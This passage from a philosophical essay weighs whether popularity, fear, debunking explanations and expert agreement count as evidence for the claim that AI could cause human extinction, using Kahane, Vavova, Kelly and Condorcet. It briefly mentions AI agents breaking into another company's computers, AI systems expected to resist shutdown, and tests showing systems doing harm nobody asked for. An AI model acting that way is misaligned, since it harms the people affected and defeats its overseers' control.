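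If she checks the evidence, its quality screens off appeal, meaning that once she knows the quality, appeal gives her no further information about whether the claim is true. Of the 85 appealing claims with good evidence, 40 are true, the same as for the unappealing ones. For an appealing claim, checking moves the estimate from 10 percent to either 47 or 2, a much bigger change than its popularity could justify.

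These results assume that appeal alone is enough to make a claim spread. If claims needed good evidence to spread, 47 percent of those in circulation would be true whether they were appealing or not. The results also assume that true claims are no more appealing than false ones, but this assumption can be relaxed considerably. With half of the false claims still appealing, about 89 percent of the true ones would have to be appealing before appeal stopped being evidence against a claim that had spread. Good evidence must also be more common among true claims than false ones. The starting figure of 10 percent isn't essential, because a different figure would change the percentages but not whether appealing or unappealing claims were more often true.

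The most doubtful assumption is that appeal has no effect on how good the evidence looks. An appealing claim attracts talented writers, who can make it seem well supported even if it is false. If 20 percent of the appealing false claims passed a reader's check instead of 10 percent, 40 true and 90 false ones would pass, and only 31 percent of those would be true. Appeal would then still be a reason for caution after she had checked the evidence. But appealing claims attract critics too. If the critics exposed enough bad evidence that only 5 percent of the appealing false claims passed, 64 percent of the appealing claims that passed would be true. The extinction claim has attracted many writers and many critics, and it is hard to say which have had more effect on the evidence a reader finds.

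The extinction claim is not clearly appealing, since it attracts attention but did badly when people compared it with other messages about AI. Whether selection for appeal counts against the claim depends on which kind of appeal makes claims spread. Attracting attention seems more likely to matter, since people can share a thread without wanting to join a campaign.

### Arguments, authorities and readers who make mistakes

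Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* applies the idea of screening off to experts. In its example, Arthur judges a surprising statement about rocks 90 percent likely to be true when it comes from a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one 10 percent likely when it comes from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. These estimates are sensible when neither speaker gives reasons. But if a speaker sets out the whole argument and Arthur can follow it, the speaker's reputation provides little further evidence about whether the statement is true.

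If that is right about reputation, it should be right about popularity too. Someone who has checked each step of Hinton's argument that survival helps with most goals, and found it sound, gains little further evidence for the argument from learning that millions find it chilling.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, gives a reason to think that other people's opinions can still matter. John Stuart Mill had called such opinions second-hand evidence, which only prompts a thinker to look for the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes. If you do a long calculation and find that several other people got a different answer, you should worry even though you had all the same numbers, because their answers are evidence about how well you did the calculation.

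Kelly's reply applies to most readers of the AI debate, who can follow the argument in outline but can't be sure they would notice a faulty step. For them, knowing the argument reduces the evidential weight of authority but doesn't eliminate it. However, his reply supports listening to people who have checked the argument, and most people who find a claim appealing have not checked the argument for it.

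### What a debunking argument has to show

A successful debunking argument traces a belief to a process unconnected with its truth. People would then be as likely to hold the belief if it were false as if it were true (a likelihood ratio of 1), so their holding it isn't evidence either way. Korman finds such arguments in disputes about subjects including colour, mathematics, religion and time.

Critics often have little evidence for their explanations. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences make a surprising guess about where a view came from, then treat the guess as established, and then treat the view as discredited. His example is the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. The suggestion that AI researchers fear extinction because of pain in infancy is a similar guess.

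Even a correct explanation of why someone holds a belief may not count against it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more gifted musician. That would help explain how he came to believe in relativity, but it would not be evidence against the theory. Kahane concludes that an explanation undermines a belief only if it accounts for the belief so fully that it leaves no role for anything connected with the truth.

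Some explanations of why a person holds a belief even support the belief. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) describes believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, if someone fears AI only because she read about AI agents breaking into another company's computers, pointing this out doesn't debunk her fear, since the break-in is relevant to the danger.

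Even if a debunking argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the claim is false. Kahane describes a doting mother who would think her son's actions admirable whatever he did. Her opinion doesn't depend on what he actually did, so hearing it shouldn't change a stranger's estimate of his behavior. The stranger would be wrong to infer that he must have done something shameful, because she would also praise him if he had behaved well.

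Confidence in the claim may still need to fall a lot. If a man puts the chance of extinction at 40 percent only because a film terrified him, and would otherwise have said 5 percent, he should go back to 5 percent, but no lower.

A critic can also debunk both sides at once. Perhaps one person believes AI will cause extinction because dread keeps the idea on her mind, and another rejects it because he can't bear to think about it. If those explanations are complete, neither belief is justified, although one of them must be true.

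### When independent reasons remain

Marx's disease might have started him thinking about alienation and then made him look for good reasons for what he already believed. If he found some and they kept him convinced, Kahane thinks the disease no longer undermines the belief. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the bias that produced the belief also produces the reasons for it.

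A belief that rests on an argument can look the same from outside as a belief that came first and was justified with the argument later, but the two respond differently when the argument fails. A woman might become afraid of AI after watching *Terminator* at fifteen and later study the loss-of-control argument. If someone shows her a serious flaw in the argument and she becomes less worried, the argument was supporting her belief. If she is just as worried the next day and has found a new argument, her belief probably still rests on the film.

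Kahane adds that reasons eventually run out, and people then rely on intuition. A debunking argument is most effective against beliefs that rest only on intuition, because nothing else supports them once there is reason to distrust the intuition. He is writing about moral beliefs, but some beliefs about AI are in a similar position. People can give reasons for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown. They find it much harder to give reasons for a probability of 30 percent instead of 3, and Alex Turner calls his own estimate of about one in three intuitive. Showing that fear shaped such a number would be a good reason to distrust it, but would not weaken the argument for expecting some resistance to shutdown.

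### Learning that something irrelevant shaped a belief

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed that he might accept it because he had studied at Oxford.

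In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Katia Vavova uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected your belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has some, so they can't all give you a reason to abandon the belief. She argues that you should lose confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

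She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and become convinced that the therapy works. An email then tells you that half the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues, and that all of them ended up believing what the cues suggested. You can't find out which version you saw. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been lucky enough to miss the cues.

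A numerical example shows how much confidence you should lose. Suppose you started at 50 percent and that people who see no cues reach the right conclusion nine times in ten. Before the email, your verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9, so you should be 90 percent sure that pet therapy works. After the email, there is an even chance that you would have reached this verdict whatever the data showed. The probability of the verdict is then 95 percent if pet therapy works (half of 100 plus half of 90) and 55 percent if it doesn't (half of 100 plus half of 10). The ratio falls to about 1.7, so you should be about 63 percent sure. You would have to go back to 50 percent only if you knew that you had seen the cues.

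Most debunking arguments about AI are probably like the email. They give some reason to think that fear or loyalty distorted a judgement, but they don't show that the judgement had no other basis. The judgement should therefore get less weight, but still some.

Two students who are equally open-minded about AI could end up in Cohen's situation. One joins a club whose members expect extinction, the other joins a club whose members laugh at the idea, and after a year each agrees with her friends. If neither has any reason to think her own club is better at judging the question, both should be less sure. Neither can reply that she was lucky to join the club that was right. But one of them could fairly reply that her club read both sides while the other read only its own, because she can establish that without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

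Vavova reports that White thinks such cases are troubling because they involve disagreement, so Cohen should worry because equally able philosophers think he is wrong. Vavova rejects this explanation, because a bias that everyone shared would be a problem even if nobody disagreed. Her view seems the better one for AI. If everyone were too frightened of powerful machines, or too complacent about them, their agreement would not make their opinion more reliable.

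White also worries that people would lose nearly all their beliefs if they had to prove their own reliability independently. Vavova agrees that nobody could do this, so her rule depends only on whether there is good reason to suspect an error. A critic of the extinction claim therefore has to do more than point out that fear could have distorted somebody's thinking, since it could do that on any serious subject. Roniger's experiment gives a better reason for suspicion, because it found that the frightening article tended to raise people's ratings of the risk. A participant who learned that she had read that article could lower her rating to compensate. Vavova notes that people often can't correct for an influence without knowing its direction.

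Sometimes a person suspects that something influenced her belief but can't tell whether it did any harm. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", where such a discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the worry can still be a reason to act. For example, somebody who learned about AI entirely from friends who fear it could keep her estimate for now and spend a weekend reading the best critics.

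### When fear tracks danger

A widespread fear of AI might be evidence of danger even if few people could defend it in an argument, because fear can carry information that the frightened person can't put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, sometimes feels uneasy about a patient before she can say why. Her colleagues are right to take this seriously, because she has seen hundreds of patients and usually found out within days which of them got worse.

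This is the best case for treating the public's alarm as a sign of danger, but it depends on feedback. The nurse learned from patients who recovered or died when she hadn't expected them to. Nobody has had such feedback about human extinction, so if people's fear of it is ten times too strong or too weak, nothing has happened that would have corrected it.

Animals that ignored predators left fewer descendants, so evolution may have made inherited fears of predators roughly accurate. But inherited fears may be a poor guide to newer dangers. Kahane describes the psychologist Joshua Greene's suggestion that people have a strong inborn reaction to hurting someone with their own hands, because such violence is ancient, and a much weaker one to killing from a distance, which is recent. If fear works the same way, people may be too afraid of AI because it resembles a hostile stranger, or not afraid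 enough because it doesn't look like a predator. Kahane warns that such evolutionary explanations make very ambitious claims about causes, so it would be rash to rely on either possibility.

Fear responds to how bad an outcome would be as well as to how likely it is. The death of everyone is horrible to imagine whether the chance is one in two or one in ten thousand. A person who feels dread when she imagines it learns that she cares about humanity, but she learns very little about how likely extinction is.

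People do get feedback on some parts of the extinction claim. Some researchers expected AI systems to do harmful things that nobody had asked for. They could have been wrong, but tests and incidents have since shown that some systems do. This feedback may have made the fears of people who work with these systems every day better informed. But it covers only the early steps of the argument. Someone can repeatedly be right about how models behave in tests and still have had no practice at judging whether a much more powerful system would kill everyone, or whether people would stop it in time.

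### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can be good evidence even when nobody explains their reasons. In Kelly's example, you think the recycling collection is tomorrow but see that all your neighbours have put their bins out today. You should put yours out too, because one of them may have read a notice that you missed.

However, agreement is not evidence for someone who knows that it has a cause unrelated to the truth. Kelly imagines framing a butler so skilfully that the police and the public reasonably conclude he is guilty. The framer learns nothing about the butler's guilt from their agreement, because he arranged the evidence himself. Kelly also argues that if scientists found that evolution had wired belief in God into everyone's brain for reasons unrelated to whether God exists, the fact that everyone believed would no longer be evidence that God exists.

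Kahane quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Derek Parfit about attitudes that evolution explains. Parfit thought that such an explanation leaves open whether an attitude is justified, but undermines the argument that it must be justified because everybody has it. In the same way, Slovic's work on dread undermines the argument that the danger from AI must be real because so many people dread it.

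The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, shows how strong the evidence from agreement could be under better conditions. Suppose each member of a group has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of 11 people will be right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2 percent of the time. If they all copy one person who is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will also be right 60 percent of the time, however large the group. So a large group is more reliable than a single member only if its members are better than chance and make their mistakes independently.

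The general public's opinions aren't independent enough, since most people who have heard of the danger heard of it from the same few sources. The public probably isn't competent enough to judge the question, either. That doesn't mean the public is wrong, because doing even slightly worse than chance on this question would take a systematic bias, and nobody knows which way the public is biased.

Researchers are better placed to judge, but less so than you would expect from how many there are. Their opinions are not fully independent, since many who fear extinction have read the same books and discussed them with one another, and many of those who dismiss it work for the same few companies. Judging the extinction claim also requires knowledge of epidemics and of how governments behave in an emergency, and someone who knows how to train a language model may know little about either.

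People with the most knowledge also tend to have the most at stake. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues make this point about academics and artists who criticise AI, and repeat the psychologist Paul Bloom's joke that asking professors about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. They also describe how agreement can reinforce itself. It is probably reasonable to adopt a view that respected people around you hold, but if people attack anyone who dissents, the consensus will look larger than it is. Their examples come from opponents of AI, but the same could happen in a company that builds AI or a group that fears it.

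Kumar and colleagues' own essay shows how agreement could be stronger evidence. The four of them range from cautiously optimistic to extremely worried about AI, and they deliberately collaborated despite their disagreements. They concluded that several popular complaints about AI are weak, including the claim that chatbots do great damage to the environment, but they listed human extinction among the concerns that deserve serious attention. When people with opposite leanings agree, a shared bias is a less likely explanation. However, the four belong to the same university laboratory, so their views are far from independent, and they can take extinction seriously without thinking it probable.

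Well-informed people still disagree about the size of the risk. The specialists and superforecasters gave very different estimates even at the end of their four-month tournament. They can't both be close to the truth, so at least one capable, well-informed group is judging the question badly. Someone who wants to defer to the experts would first have to choose between the two groups, without any past cases of human extinction on which to compare their records.

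### Why a belief's effects don't bear on its truth

A belief can do harm whether it is true or false. Abrams argues that expecting an apocalypse can make people more willing to take or support extreme action. Besides the attack on Altman's home, she describes the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and violence as a way to stop it. She also mentions Ted Kaczynski, who killed and injured people with bombs for nearly twenty years and began his manifesto by calling the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race.

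These alarming cases can't show how much violence the warnings cause. Millions of people think AI might destroy humanity, very few have attacked anyone, and some of those few might have turned violent over something else. Even if Abrams is right about every case, the violence has no bearing on whether the extinction claim is true. Someone convinced that a company will kill his family may attack it whether he is right or wrong, so the attack is about as likely either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Likewise, the number of Kaczynski's victims is not evidence about whether the Industrial Revolution did more harm than good.

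Kahane describes an old argument with the same fault. Some people think that if evolution produced human beings, nothing matters, and that since this would be awful, the theory of evolution must be false. He thinks the first step is wrong, but says that even if it were right, finding a conclusion disturbing is no reason to reject the premises that lead to it. Someone who rejects the extinction claim because it drives teenagers to despair makes the same mistake, as does someone who accepts it because it has brought welcome attention to AI safety.

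Predictions are a partial exception, because believing one can change whether it comes true. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can cause it to fail, if customers believe the rumour and withdraw their money. Warnings about AI could make a catastrophe less likely by persuading governments to impose safety rules, or more likely by convincing them that AI is so powerful that they must build it before their rivals do. Belief in the warnings is then one of the causes of what happens, so anyone estimating the risk should allow for it, but they still need other evidence to judge how dangerous AI would be without that belief.

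The harm a warning might do is a good reason to be careful about when and how to give it. Someone who thinks she smells smoke in a crowded theatre should be surer before shouting than before quietly telling an usher, because shouting could start a stampede. The larger the crowd, the surer she should be before she shouts, but the size of the crowd doesn't change the chance that the theatre is on fire.
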